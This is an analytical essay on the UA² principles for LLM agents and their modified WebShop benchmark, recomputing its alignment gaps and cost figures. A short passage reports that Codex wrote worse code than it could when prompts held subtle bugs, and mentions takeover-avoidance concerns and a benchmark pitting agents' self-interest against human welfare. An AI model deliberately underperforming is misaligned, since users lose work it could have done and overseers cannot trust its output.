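# Unified alignment for agents (UA²): aligning LLM agents with people, their environment and their own limits

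## The three principles and the case for them

Unified Alignment for Agents (UA²) is a set of principles for designing LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until it finishes a task. Under UA², an agent should align simultaneously with human intentions (what its user wants), environmental dynamics (the rules by which its surroundings change) and self-constraints (limits on its own operation, chiefly money and time).

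A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop. The program gives the model the task and an observation, such as the contents of a web page, and the model produces an action, such as a search or a click. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the agent's context at step t as c(t) = (o(1), a(1), …, o(t)), which contains all its observations and actions so far. The agent picks its next action a(t) based on this context. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark does not measure anything its scoring rule leaves out, and much of the case for UA² rests on such omissions.

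Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed UA² in *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment*, posted as a preprint on arXiv in February 2024. The fourteen authors came from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first author's CV (Yang, 2024) lists the paper under both ICLR's *Workshop on Large Language Models for Agents*, which met in May, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference whose proceedings followed in July. The ICML title begins with "Position:", the conference's label for papers that argue for a view. The abstract barely changed between February and July.

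### Three roles, three principles

UA² has one principle for each of the three roles in an agent's work: the human who sets the task, the environment in which the task happens, and the agent itself. Suppose a user types, "Get me a train to my sister's wedding on Saturday."

The sentence leaves out most of what this user wants. The train has to arrive before the ceremony. The user hates changing trains, would pay a bit more to avoid it, and does not want card details left on an unfamiliar website. Yang and colleagues count all of this as human intentions, which for them include the user's profile, ambiguity in the wording and safety concerns. They point out that most alignment research on language models deals with one prompt and one response, while an agent works over many turns. This gives the agent more chances to go wrong, but also lets it find out what the user meant by asking, or by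 trying something and correcting itself after seeing the result.

For environmental dynamics the authors use a transition formula:

s(n+1) ~ π(s(n), a(n))

Here s(n) is the state of the environment at step n, a(n) is the agent's action, and ~ means that the next state is drawn from the probability distribution π. In this formula π describes how the environment responds, although most people who write about agents, including Yao and colleagues, use it for the agent's way of choosing actions. In the train example, the state includes every unsold seat and every fare. The action might be a click on "reserve", and the next state has one fewer unsold seat or an error page.

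Three features of real environments make π hard to work with.

- **Partial observability.** The agent never has s(n) itself, only a page that shows some of it. If the site lists ten trains and the best one is eleventh, the agent's view is the same as if that train did not exist. It has to act on its history and a guess.
- **Change over time.** The rule may itself depend on n, so that π(n) replaces π. An agent that learned in the morning that the site holds a fare for twenty minutes may find that false on a busy evening. Seats also sell while the agent is still working out what to do.
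- **Chance.** Even with the full state and a fixed rule, the same click can lead to different results. If each of five booking steps works nine times in ten, all five work only 59% of the time, and after one failure the agent cannot tell a mistake from bad luck.

Looking at more pages helps an agent find hidden trains, but when a payment server fails at random, the sensible response is to try again. Yang and colleagues agree with earlier proposals to give agents a world model, a component that predicts an action's effects.

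Self-constraints are limits on the resources the agent uses to do its work, such as fees for each call to a commercial model, time and, for a robot, battery. The traveller's ticket budget belongs to human intentions, because it is part of what the user wants. An agent that spends six dollars in model fees to find a fare four dollars cheaper violates the self-constraints principle, even though it stays within the ticket budget.

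Yang and colleagues use "self-constraints" to mean limits on money and time, though to readers from AI safety the term may suggest limits on what an agent will let itself do. They treat safety as part of human intentions, as one of the things a user wants without saying so. They also link safety to environmental dynamics, since an agent that can predict the effect of an action is better able to notice that the action is destructive. They left experiments on safety for later.

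A drawback of this three-role scheme is that it includes the person who sets the task but not bystanders. An agent that faithfully carried out a user's intention to defraud the railway would satisfy the first principle as worded. UA² mostly passes over the question of whose wishes should be the target, which Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) had already raised in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They asked whether it should be the wishes of an individual, a company or all of humanity, and treated this as a moral question that comes with the technical one.

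### What "alignment" covers here

Under UA², an agent is misaligned if it misreads a timetable or runs up a large bill. Many safety researchers would call such an agent aligned but not very good at its job.

Kenton and colleagues draw the distinction behind that reaction, between the problem of creating an agent that behaves as a human wants (behaviour alignment) and the problem of creating one that *intends* to do what a human wants (intent alignment). An agent with the right intent can still behave wrongly if it lacks competence, but those failures are mistakes, not malice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes the best-known version of the narrow definition, from Paul Christiano: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." UA² is a theory of behaviour alignment with a cost limit added.

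There is a decent case for using "alignment" this widely. The traveller misses the wedding whether the agent misunderstood the request, failed to notice that the train had sold out, or ran out of budget at the checkout, and a developer needs some word for the whole gap between what the user hoped for and what the user got. The usage also has precedents. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call it Task Reliability, under which an AI is aligned if it does what we want and misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output. They find a more specific version in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which called models misaligned with their users for being, among other things, unhelpful. Developers can also measure behaviour, whereas Kenton and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to define mathematically what it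 means for an AI system to try to do something.

The case against the wide use is that it mixes safety with capability, which other researchers have deliberately separated. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, counts a model as misaligned only if it could have produced the output the user preferred. A weak model that writes bad code because it lacks the ability would not count. In the paper's experiment, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when its prompts contained subtle bugs, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The narrow use also appears in recent benchmarks. *ConflictBench* (2026) puts agents in situations that set human welfare against their own interests, and its grading instructions class a failed rescue as an alignment success if the AI made a real attempt but lacked the ability, whereas UA² would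 class it as a failure.

*Safetywashing* (2024) gives one reason to think the mixing does harm. Among base models, which have not been trained for chat, it found a 64.2% correlation between general capabilities and scores on MT-Bench, which it treats as an alignment test. A laboratory can therefore report progress on alignment when it has mainly built a more capable model. Jha and colleagues argue that the goals can also conflict. On the conception they call Takeover Avoidance, the danger comes from a highly competent system that pursues the wrong ends, and making such a system more reliable may make things worse. For example, reducing hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, is clearly good for Task Reliability, but a researcher worried about takeover may object unless other safeguards come with it. UA²'s second principle raises the same worry, because an agent that predicts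 its environment better is more aligned in UA²'s sense but also more capable of harm if its aims are bad.

The critics seem right that we can infer little about an agent's aims from its failures, but their objection to the vocabulary seems weaker. Yang and colleagues define the three principles separately, so a careful reader can distinguish an agent that exceeds its budget from one that betrays its user. The problem of inferring aims also affects the first principle, human intentions. An agent that fails to work out that the user hates changing trains may be bad at working things out, so we can learn little from a poor result here about what it was trying to do.

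Unstated wishes raise another problem for both wide and narrow definitions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, and that one should judge alignment against targets fixed in advance. For example, after missing the ceremony, the traveller may believe they had always wanted the earlier train. Anyone who tests an agent on implicit preferences therefore has to write them down before the run, as Yang and colleagues did for their version of WebShop, a simulated online shop.

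### The field in early 2024

The authors' main evidence that researchers had neglected the three requirements is a survey of 19 agent benchmarks in the February preprint. They checked whether each benchmark requires the agent to infer the user's real goal, whether its environment is partly hidden, changes over time or involves chance, and whether it tracks the agent's resources. None required the agent to infer the user's goal. Six counted the agent's actions, and none counted money. Benchmarks set in software generally lagged behind "embodied" ones, in which the agent controls a real or simulated body.

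These counts describe the field in early 2024, and some gaps matter more than others. Leaving out money is a minor omission, since anyone who runs an agent on an existing benchmark can add up the fees afterwards. Leaving out inferred intentions is more serious, because testing whether an agent can find out what the user meant requires new tasks that aren't fully specified. The survey also takes its criteria from the principles it supports. It can show that benchmarks lacked these features, but experiments are needed to find out whether agents do worse when the features are present.

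Yang and colleagues reviewed methods for building agents in the same way. Three of these matter for the rest of the argument.

ReAct is the simplest. The model writes out thoughts between its actions. These thoughts don't change the environment, but they stay in the context, where they can guide later steps. Why this helps is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the gains come from worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the task, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions.

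*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds learning from failure. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, the program stores it in a memory that usually holds one to three notes, and the agent starts over.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents LATS, a method that explores many courses of action as branches of a tree. At each step, LATS samples several candidate actions, has the model score where they lead, and returns to the promising branches until it succeeds or reaches a limit. In the paper's shopping tests, the limit was 30 complete attempts, with five candidates at each expansion.

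Yang and colleagues cite Reflexion and LATS as methods that fall short of unified alignment. Both learn about the environment through repeated trials, each of which uses model calls and time, so they put environmental dynamics ahead of self-constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS is expensive to run, but reply that the number of branches can be adjusted. On a question-answering test, LATS's accuracy rose from 44% to 61% as the cap on attempts rose from 10 to 50, and a user with less money can stop at 10. The criticism therefore applies more to particular settings of LATS than to the method itself.

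These methods have another problem that a bigger budget does not fix. Shinn and colleagues reset the environment between attempts, and Zhou and colleagues state that LATS assumes one can return to earlier states. That is possible in a simulated shop, but not after buying a non-refundable train ticket. By UA²'s own standard, this seems to me too weak a notion of learning the environment, because an agent that needs to undo its purchases has not adapted to a world where purchases are final.

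### Together, or one at a time?

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues advocate "simultaneous alignment" and write that their experiments "further prove the importance of the principles". The second claim is weaker, because each principle could be important without anyone having to pursue all three together.

One sense in which they do belong together is easy to establish. Written as a decision problem, the agent should choose its actions to maximise

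E[U(outcome)] − C(actions)

where U is how much the user values the outcome, C is the agent's running cost in the same units, and the expectation E depends on π, the way the environment responds. Human intentions, self-constraints and environmental dynamics supply one term each, and a change in any of them can change the best plan. If model fees fall tenfold, it pays to search more trains. If the user turns out not to mind changing trains, it pays to search fewer. This holds for almost any agent with a budget, and nobody needs a survey of 19 benchmarks to see it.

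The expression also raises doubt about whether the three principles are distinct. If the user pays the model fees, C is one more thing the user cares about, so self-constraints become a special case of human intentions. Knowledge of the environment also serves those intentions. The best case for keeping the three separate is practical, because their failures have different remedies and the survey suggests that benchmark designers forgot about cost when they had no reminder of it.

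A stronger claim would be that researchers must work on the three together, because progress on one by itself does not carry over. There is less evidence for this. The counterexamples show a conflict between learning about the environment and saving money. They do not involve human intentions, although these could plausibly play a part, since every clarifying question takes time. The conflict is also compatible with a modular approach, in which one team builds a model of the user's preferences, another a world model and a third a controller that decides when to stop spending. To rule that out, an experiment would have to switch each requirement on and off in a single environment, alone and in combination, and find that methods which do well on the requirements separately do badly when they have to meet all three.

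## The modified online shop and its measures

Yang and colleagues ran a partial test of the three principles. They added one feature to WebShop for each principle, then tested agents in the full version and in versions with one feature switched off. The settings and numbers come from the February preprint.

### The original WebShop

For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) copied 1,181,436 products from Amazon in five categories (fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food) and paid crowdworkers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. Each worker saw one product and wrote an instruction that should lead an assistant to it. The agent reads the instruction, types a search and gets 50 products on five pages of ten. It can open a product, read its details, choose a size or colour, go back and search again. Buying something ends the task. If the agent pastes the whole instruction into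 the search box, the target is missing from the 50 results more than half the time.

Each product has hidden attributes, which are short phrases such as "sensitive skin" that count towards the score but are never listed for the agent. To find them, Yao and colleagues extracted characteristic two-word phrases from the product texts and removed the meaningless ones by hand. This left 670 attributes in total, with about three per product. In the original shop, the instructions express these attributes in other words. A request for sneakers that are "good in rain weather" and have "puffy soles", for example, stands for "waterproof" and "soft sole", so an agent that reads the instruction carefully has all the information it needs for a perfect score.

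The reward for a purchase is

r = r(type) × (|U(att) ∩ Y(att)| + |U(opt) ∩ Y(opt)| + 1[price ≤ limit]) / (|U(att)| + |U(opt)| + 1)

U(att) and U(opt) are the attributes and options that the task requires, and Y(att) and Y(opt) are those of the product the agent bought. The bracket with the price is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. So the fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets. The factor r(type) is 1 for the right kind of product and drops to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for the wrong kind. Without it, an agent sent out for plant-based meat could score well with butter, which may also be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. (In their appendix, the authors print the condition for 0.5 in a form that would halve the reward for well-matched products, presumably by mistake.)

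The reward is the average of r over all tasks, multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0 to 100. The success rate is the share of tasks with r = 1. In the original shop, a crude rule that searches for the exact instruction and buys the first result scored 45.6 and succeeded on 9.6% of tasks, while the best crowdworkers scored 82.1 and succeeded on 59.6%. Yang and colleagues set different tasks, so these numbers don't carry over exactly, but a reward of about 50 probably doesn't mean that an agent is halfway to competence.

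The automatic score is also somewhat harsh, because it counts only exact phrases. If the task requires "lightweight" and the product page has "easy carry", the agent gets no credit. When Yao and colleagues rescored by hand 100 purchases made by expert shoppers, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9. A follow-up, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, closed most of this difference with a reward function that recognises synonyms, which gives 87.7. Yang and colleagues kept the original rules, so agents in their shop can still lose points on products that would satisfy a human customer.

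### Ten users with preferences

To test alignment with human intentions, Yang and colleagues invented ten users and gave each a series of 50 instructions, making 500 tasks of three kinds. Each user has one lasting preference, tied to one hidden attribute. For example, the user who wants cruelty-free products has the profile sentence "I cannot care enough for the cute creatures in this world", which accompanies all 50 of that user's instructions.

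- In 298 tasks the lasting preference applies. The user asks for a toner for sensitive skin under 50 dollars, and the agent should work out that it must also be cruelty-free.
- In 97 tasks the preference is irrelevant. The same user wants a nightstand that is easy to install.
- In 105 tasks the preference applies, and the agent also has to infer a second one from the user's earlier instructions.

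One task of the last kind is a request for eco-friendly face towels, "based on my purchase preference from history". Three attributes count towards the score. The user states "eco friendly", the profile implies "cruelty-free", and the history points to "sensitive skin", which eight of the ten previous instructions mention. (A ninth mentions sensitive hands.)

The request names no options and no price limit. Suppose the agent buys the right type of product and gets the point for price. Four points are then available in the full shop, three for attributes and one for price. In one of the reduced versions, the score ignores the two hidden preferences, so only two points are available.

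| Attributes of the towels | Score with hidden preferences | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Eco-friendly only | 2/4 = 50 | 2/2 = 100 |
| Eco-friendly and cruelty-free | 3/4 = 75 | 2/2 = 100 |
| All three | 4/4 = 100 | 2/2 = 100 |
| Cruelty-free and for sensitive skin, but not eco-friendly | 3/4 = 75 | 1/2 = 50 |

An agent that does exactly what the user typed gets half marks in the full shop. This seems a fair way to measure missed intentions.

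The inference is fairly easy, though. The agent sees the profile sentence every time, and the words "from history" indicate where to find the rest. The tasks are also ordered so that the attribute to infer appears clearly more often in the recent history than competing attributes, so a short script that counts phrases could often find it. An agent's earlier mistakes don't mislead it later, because the history lists what the user asked for rather than what the agent bought.

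Knowing when a preference does not apply should be the harder part, but the 97 tasks in which the preference is irrelevant hardly test this, because the reward formula does not penalize surplus attributes. An agent that assumes the animal lover wants a cruelty-free nightstand loses no reward unless the extra words make its search worse.

### Search results that respond to clicks

The original search engine always returns the same list for the same query. To introduce environmental dynamics, Yang and colleagues added a step that reorders this list based on the agent's previous clicks. The step combines two scores, weighted 0.8 and 0.2.

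The first score comes from collaborative filtering, the method behind recommendations of the type "customers like you also bought". This needs other customers, so the authors had ChatGPT invent 30 of them and play their parts. Sarah is a software engineer of 32 who loves gadgets, and Noah is a retired teacher of 75 who wants devices that are easy to use. For each character, ChatGPT received a query with 50 products and ranked them by that character's taste. The shop then compares the agent's clicks with these rankings. If S(i) is the correlation between the agent's clicks and the ratings R(i, j) that simulated shopper i gives to the products j, then product j gets the score

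Σ S(i) R(i, j) / Σ S(i)

with both sums running over the 30 shoppers. An agent that has mostly clicked on gadgets will resemble Sarah, and the products Sarah likes will move up.

The second score comes from a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of items that are both good and different from each other. For two products with quality scores q(1) and q(2) and similarity s, the model gives the pair a weight proportional to

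q(1)² q(2)² (1 − s²)

Two near-identical bottles of shampoo have s close to 1, so the pair gets almost no weight however good each bottle is. The algorithm starts with the best product and keeps adding whichever product most increases the set's weight, which spreads out the duplicates.

With this change, the results depend on the tastes of 30 shoppers and how the agent's clicks compare with them. The agent cannot see either directly, so the shop is partially observable in the sense of the second principle. The results also change over time, but only in response to the agent's clicks. Each agent has its own login, so nobody else's behaviour affects it, and products don't sell out while it is thinking. The reordering moves products within the list without removing them, so the agent can page further if the order is unhelpful.

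It's also unclear why personalised results should count as an obstacle, since real shops use them to help customers find things. Here the ranking follows the agent's clicks, including those made while exploring or by mistake, and matches them to 30 characters unrelated to the ten test users. This presumably makes the right product harder to find in some tasks and easier in others.

Eight annotators ranked products for five queries as a check on whether ChatGPT's rankings resemble human ones. The average agreement was 0.871 on NDCG, a measure that compares two rankings, gives most weight to the top places and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The averages for single annotators ran from 0.828 to 0.935. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because even a random order can get a fairly high NDCG, and the paper reports neither that baseline nor how well the annotators agreed with each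 other. The resemblance may not matter much for the experiment, since the simulated shoppers only have to shift the results in some systematic way, and they could do that even with quite odd tastes.

### Counting the cost

For self-constraints, Yang and colleagues added a counter for money and time. The money is the official price of each call to a commercial language model. The time is a sum of fixed delays, one for each kind of action, which they set by trying out the actions on the website and averaging its response times. If opening a product counts as an ordinary click, a purchase in which the agent runs one search, opens one product, reads its features and buys it adds up as follows.

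| Action | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|
| Start the task | 0.1874 |
| Search | 0.5966 |
| Open a product | 0.2896 |
| Open its "Features" page | 0.2167 |
| Go back to the product | 0.2545 |
| Buy | 0.1920 |
| **Total** | **1.7368** |

Looking at the instruction history, which the agent needs for the face towels, costs another 0.2645 seconds. An invalid action costs 0.3234.

The time measure assigns no delay to a thought and leaves out the time that the language model takes to respond. UA² justifies this on the grounds that the fees already reflect the model calls. Fixed delays also prevent a slow network from distorting comparisons between agents. But users care about the total wait, and with a large model, most of that wait may well be the model's response time. An agent could write three pages of deliberation before every click and still appear as fast as one that makes the same clicks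 at once, so the time figures are best read as a weighted count of clicks.

### The two alignment gaps

To measure how well an agent copes with each added feature, Yang and colleagues ran it in the full shop and again in two reduced ones. In the first reduced shop, the score ignores the hidden preferences from the profile and the history. The second has no reordering of search results. If R(full) is the agent's average reward in the full shop, and R(HI) and R(ED) are its rewards in the shops without human intentions and without environmental dynamics, the preprint defines the alignment gaps as

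G(HI) = (R(full) − R(HI)) / R(full) × 100%

G(ED) = (R(full) − R(ED)) / R(full) × 100%

The first formula seems to have the wrong sign. The authors expect agents to do better without the hidden preferences, which would make the gap negative. For example, an agent that scores 50 in the full shop and 55 in the reduced one has a gap of −10%. Yet 15 of the 16 gaps they report are positive, and they treat smaller values as better. The results make sense if the two terms are swapped, so that the gap is (R(reduced) − R(full)) / R(full), the agent's relative improvement when the feature is removed.

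For the search results, the difference matters more than a typing error usually would. Taken literally, a positive G(ED) means that the agents did *better* with personalised results, which is possible because personalisation can help. This is clearly not the intended meaning, since the paper describes the gap as a failure to align with the environment. But its results tables list only the gaps and the rewards in the full shop, so a reader cannot confirm this by recomputing the gaps.

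Even with the sign corrected, G(HI) is a strange measure of how well an agent understands its user. Take a single purchase of the right type. Let v be the share of the explicit requirements it meets (price included), h the share of the hidden preferences it meets, and w the share of all requirements that are hidden. Then

R(full) = (1 − w)v + wh

R(HI) = v

R(HI) − R(full) = w(v − h)

For the towels that are only eco-friendly, v = 1, h = 0 and w = 1/2, which gives the drop from 100 to 50. The gap therefore depends on how much worse the agent does on hidden preferences than on explicit requests. An agent that meets half of each has a gap of zero, although it misses half of what the user wants. If it then learns to follow explicit instructions perfectly and gets no worse at anything else, its gap goes up, so a small gap is a good result only when the reward is also high.

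Another problem is that dividing by R(full) magnifies the gaps of weak agents. A rise from 10 to 15 points is a gap of 50%, while a rise from 60 to 65 is a gap of about 8%. "Unified Alignment for Agents" acknowledges this for the weakest methods it tests and tells readers to disregard their gaps.

There is no gap for self-constraints. Switching off the counter would not change what an agent earns, so the authors simply report its spending. They also never tested a shop with *both* other features removed. With that fourth version, one could calculate

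R(full) − R(HI) − R(ED) + R(neither)

which is zero if the effects of hidden preferences and shifting search results simply add up. A value well below zero would mean that agents have particular trouble with the two together, and this would be direct evidence for treating them as one problem. The three versions that exist can show at most that each feature matters when the other is present.

### What is missing from the shop

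Yang and colleagues present the shop and its measures as a proof of concept, and they plan to add safety concerns and random events later. Both omissions are large by their own principles. In this shop, the worst possible purchase scores zero and harms nobody, and payments never fail and pages never time out at random.

The ten users also exist only as text, so an agent unsure whether the face towels should suit sensitive skin cannot ask them. The paper leaves out methods that consult people because of the effort of involving humans in the tests. The shop therefore covers only half of the paper's first principle, inferring what the user wants from written clues but not finding out by conversation. For many real errands, asking one short question would take less effort and be more reliable than reading ten old instructions.

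Finally, the shop does not enforce the self-constraints. A counter records what an agent has spent, but no budget stops it. The closest thing to a hard limit is a cap of 15 steps per task, regardless of what each step costs. An agent with only two cents to spend would have to decide whether the history is worth opening. Without a budget, it can always open the history. Because the reward does not account for spending, the agent also has no reason to forgo another five dollars of model calls if they would raise the reward by a point.

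## The authors' agent and what the tests showed

Yang and colleagues designed an agent to follow all three principles and compared it with four existing methods in the modified shop. Their agent adds a memory to ReAct, which otherwise starts every task from scratch, even for a person it has already served. The memory lets the agent look up what worked on earlier errands. The numbers again come from the February preprint.

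### How the memory works

When a user gives a new instruction, the agent goes through five steps.

1. It searches its memory of this user for the earlier instruction whose wording is closest to the new one.
2. It takes the actions stored with that instruction as a first plan and goes shopping with ReAct.
3. After the purchase, the program looks at the reward and keeps only high-reward runs.
4. A language model reads the whole run and tags its key actions, meaning those that helped to complete the task or to complete it faster. One call to the model covers all the actions.
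5. The program stores the key actions with the instruction in that user's memory.

If the agent followed an old plan, the model also assesses how well it worked, and the program stores that assessment with the old entry. On a user's first task, the memory is empty, so the agent works as ordinary ReAct.

In symbols, the memory before task t is

S = {(q, T*(q)) : q ∈ Q(t−1)}

where Q(t−1) is the set of earlier instructions from this user and T*(q) is the list of key actions for instruction q. The agent retrieves the q with the highest BM25(q, q(new)). BM25 is a standard search-engine score that counts the words two texts share, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. It matches words and takes no account of meaning.

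The design addresses each principle. The separate memory for each user serves human intentions by building up a profile of that person over time. The key actions serve environmental dynamics by recording what has worked in this shop. Reusing them is meant to serve self-constraints, since the agent doesn't have to plan every purchase from scratch, and tagging a run in one call requires fewer calls than the repeated attempts of Reflexion or LATS.

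This could help with an unstated preference. Suppose the agent once searched for "cruelty free toner" for the animal lover and got a high reward. When the same user asks for shampoo, the agent receives that search as an example and may well add "cruelty free" again. The face towel request is harder because it begins with a stock phrase about purchase history, so BM25 will probably favour earlier requests with the same phrase over requests that mention sensitive skin. The old plan may then lead the agent to open the history, but the phrase carries no information about the user's skin.

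The memory also has an advantage that has little to do with its design. In the full shop, the reward depends partly on the hidden preferences. If the filter in step 3 uses that reward (the paper describes no other), the agent learns indirectly which purchases satisfied those preferences, while ReAct never gets this feedback. Outside a simulation, the user would have to rate each purchase to provide this feedback, and the cost counter does not include that effort.

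### The set-up

The authors tested the methods in the full shop and in both reduced versions, and counted invalid actions towards the 15-step limit. They ran most methods on all 500 tasks with the same version of GPT-3.5, which is far behind today's models. LATS was too expensive for that, so they ran it on only one user's 50 tasks, using a different version of GPT-3.5 to match the original LATS paper. Its results therefore cover only one of the ten lasting preferences, and a difference between LATS and another method could come from the user or the model.

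ReAct-SC, one of the four rival methods, is new here. It adds self-consistency to ReAct, which means that the program samples several answers from the model and takes a vote. The authors used three samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at 0.05 the three samples will nearly always agree, so ReAct-SC is more or less ReAct with three times as many samples. Yang and colleagues suggest that the complicated shop calls for more samples, but more varied samples seem a likelier remedy. The result is still useful, because comparing ReAct with a near-copy gives some idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

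### The results

In this table, time and money are averages per task, and the last row is the authors' agent.

| Method | Success rate (%) | Reward | Money ($) | Time (s) | Intention gap (%) | Environment gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.0 | 50.3 | 0.013 | 1.716 | 11.7 | 14.9 |
| ReAct-SC | 7.4 | 49.9 | 0.039 | 1.720 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Reflexion | 13.8 | 44.4 | 0.045 | 5.539 | 22.5 | 25.7 |
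| LATS (50 tasks) | 10.0 | 52.4 | 5.508 | 125.935 | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| New agent | 9.6 | 51.9 | 0.014 | 1.779 | 6.7 | 14.8 |

The best evidence for the new agent is that it has the smallest intention gap of the five agents and costs about as much as ReAct. Its reward is the second highest, half a point behind LATS, which costs nearly 400 times as much.

The times show that the cheap agents did little shopping. With the shop's fixed delays, an agent needs 1.27 seconds to start a task, search once, open one product and buy it. ReAct averaged 0.45 seconds more, enough for one or two clicks but not a second search. Since a completed purchase cannot take less than 1.27 seconds, long runs must have been rare. Much of the low success rate may come from agents buying one of the first products they opened.

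Reusing old plans from memory saved neither time nor money compared with ReAct. The new agent took slightly more time (about a quarter of an average click per task) and cost slightly more (a tenth of a cent). It is still cheap to run, which is an advantage, but that is because ReAct is cheap and the memory adds little.

Reflexion has the highest success rate but the lowest reward, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its 69 perfect purchases contribute 13.8 points to the average, so its other 431 tasks must average about 35 points, compared with 46 for ReAct's imperfect tasks. Perhaps Reflexion's retries sometimes end in a worse purchase than the first attempt, or in none. Shinn and colleagues, who invented the method, had already tried it on 100 shopping requests in the original WebShop. They stopped after four rounds because it showed no sign of improving and its notes on its own failures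 were unhelpful.

### How much of this is chance?

The new agent succeeded on 48 of 500 tasks and ReAct on 40. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate p measured on n tasks:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This comes to 1.2 percentage points for ReAct and 1.3 for the new agent. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

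√(1.2² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.8

The difference is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +5. Both agents did the same tasks, so the interval is narrower if they tend to succeed on the same ones. But their results would need a correlation of about 0.8 for a lead of eight tasks to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

However, each user's tasks share a preference, and the new agent carries its memory from one of that user's tasks to the next. Results for the same user are therefore likely to resemble each other, so the experiment gives less information than 500 independent tasks would. Miller found that correcting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

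These formulas treat the tasks as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, but an agent's results also vary when it repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation over 60,000 runs on programming problems and found that the success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting the UA² preprint used for ReAct and its new agent. Success rates near 8% should vary somewhat less than rates near 50%, but the UA² preprint reports no repeated runs to show how much its own rates vary.

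LATS succeeded on five of 50 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 18%, so its rank on success means very little. Reflexion succeeded on 69 tasks and ReAct on 40. That gap is about three standard errors if one ignores the grouping, which makes it the clearest difference in success rate in the table.

### Where the smaller intention gap comes from

After correcting the sign of the gap formulas, one can calculate the rewards in the reduced shops from the gaps. For ReAct without hidden preferences, the reward is 50.3 × 1.117 = 56.2.

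| Method | Full shop | Without hidden preferences | Without reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.3 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| ReAct-SC | 49.9 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Reflexion | 44.4 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| LATS | 52.4 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| New agent | 51.9 | 55.4 | 59.6 |

Hidden preferences lowered ReAct's reward by 5.9 points and the new agent's by 3.5, a difference of 2.4. Of this, 1.6 points come from the new agent's higher reward in the full shop, which is a real improvement if it isn't noise. The other 0.8 points, about a third of the apparent progress on human intentions, come from its slightly lower reward in the shop without hidden preferences, where only the user's explicit requests count.

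The new agent gains 1.6 points out of 100 on the full-shop reward. That reward already includes the effect of putting "cruelty free" into a search, which may push out a word the user typed, though the user might be happy with that trade. The preprint doesn't report the spread of the rewards. If single purchases had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, larger than the gain.

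ReAct-SC's intention gap is 2.7 percentage points larger than ReAct's, although the two methods should behave almost identically. The new agent's gap is 5.0 points smaller than ReAct's. This improvement is larger than the accidental difference between ReAct-SC and ReAct, but not by enough to inspire much confidence.

A method can also have a low gap because it performs badly everywhere. The preprint's appendix includes three methods based on chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step in text. One of them, CoT-L2M, first breaks the problem into easier parts. It earned a reward of 9.8 and bought the right product on four of 500 tasks, yet its intention gap was 6.1% and its environment gap 8.2%, both smaller than the new agent's. Another, CoT-SC, had an environment gap of −61.9%. Yang and colleagues discount these gaps because chance can dominate them at such low rewards. But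 a weak method also has few points to lose when the shop becomes more demanding, and testing on more tasks would not change that.

LATS shows the same problem with a high starting reward. Its implied reward without hidden preferences is the highest, at 62.1, so it can lose more when those preferences count. Its gap of 18.5% looks much worse than the new agent's 6.7%, but their rewards in the full shop differ by only half a point.

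For environmental dynamics, four of the five methods have nearly the same gap, between 14.3% and 14.9%. Reordering lowered the new agent's score by 7.7 points and ReAct's by 7.5, so there is no sign that the memory helps. This isn't surprising, because although an old search query may still work after the shop has reordered its results, a stored click on the third product will probably open a different one. The authors attribute LATS's 14.3% to its many trials in the shop, but a difference of 0.6 percentage points from ReAct on a tenth of the tasks is weak evidence for that.

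### Where the text and the table disagree

In the preprint's discussion of the results, the authors write that their new framework has the top performance in average reward and success rate. In the table it is second on reward, behind LATS, and third on success, behind Reflexion and LATS. Slightly earlier in the same discussion, they correctly identify the leader on each measure. Since the mistaken sentence ends a paragraph about ReAct and ReAct-SC, they may have meant that their agent beats those two, which it does. In the appendix, they also call its success rate comparable to Reflexion's, although Reflexion succeeded on 21 more tasks.

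The time and cost comparisons don't match the table either. According to the text, LATS takes over 100 times as long as other methods and costs nearly 200 times as much.

| Comparison | Time ratio | Money ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LATS to ReAct | 73 | 424 |
| LATS to the average of the other four | 47 | 198 |
| Reflexion to ReAct | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The "nearly 200" is consistent with a comparison against the average of the other four methods, but no row of the results table shows a time ratio above 100. For Reflexion, the text reports over five times the time and three times the money. The money figure is about right, but the time figure may come from mistaking Reflexion's 5.5 seconds for a ratio.

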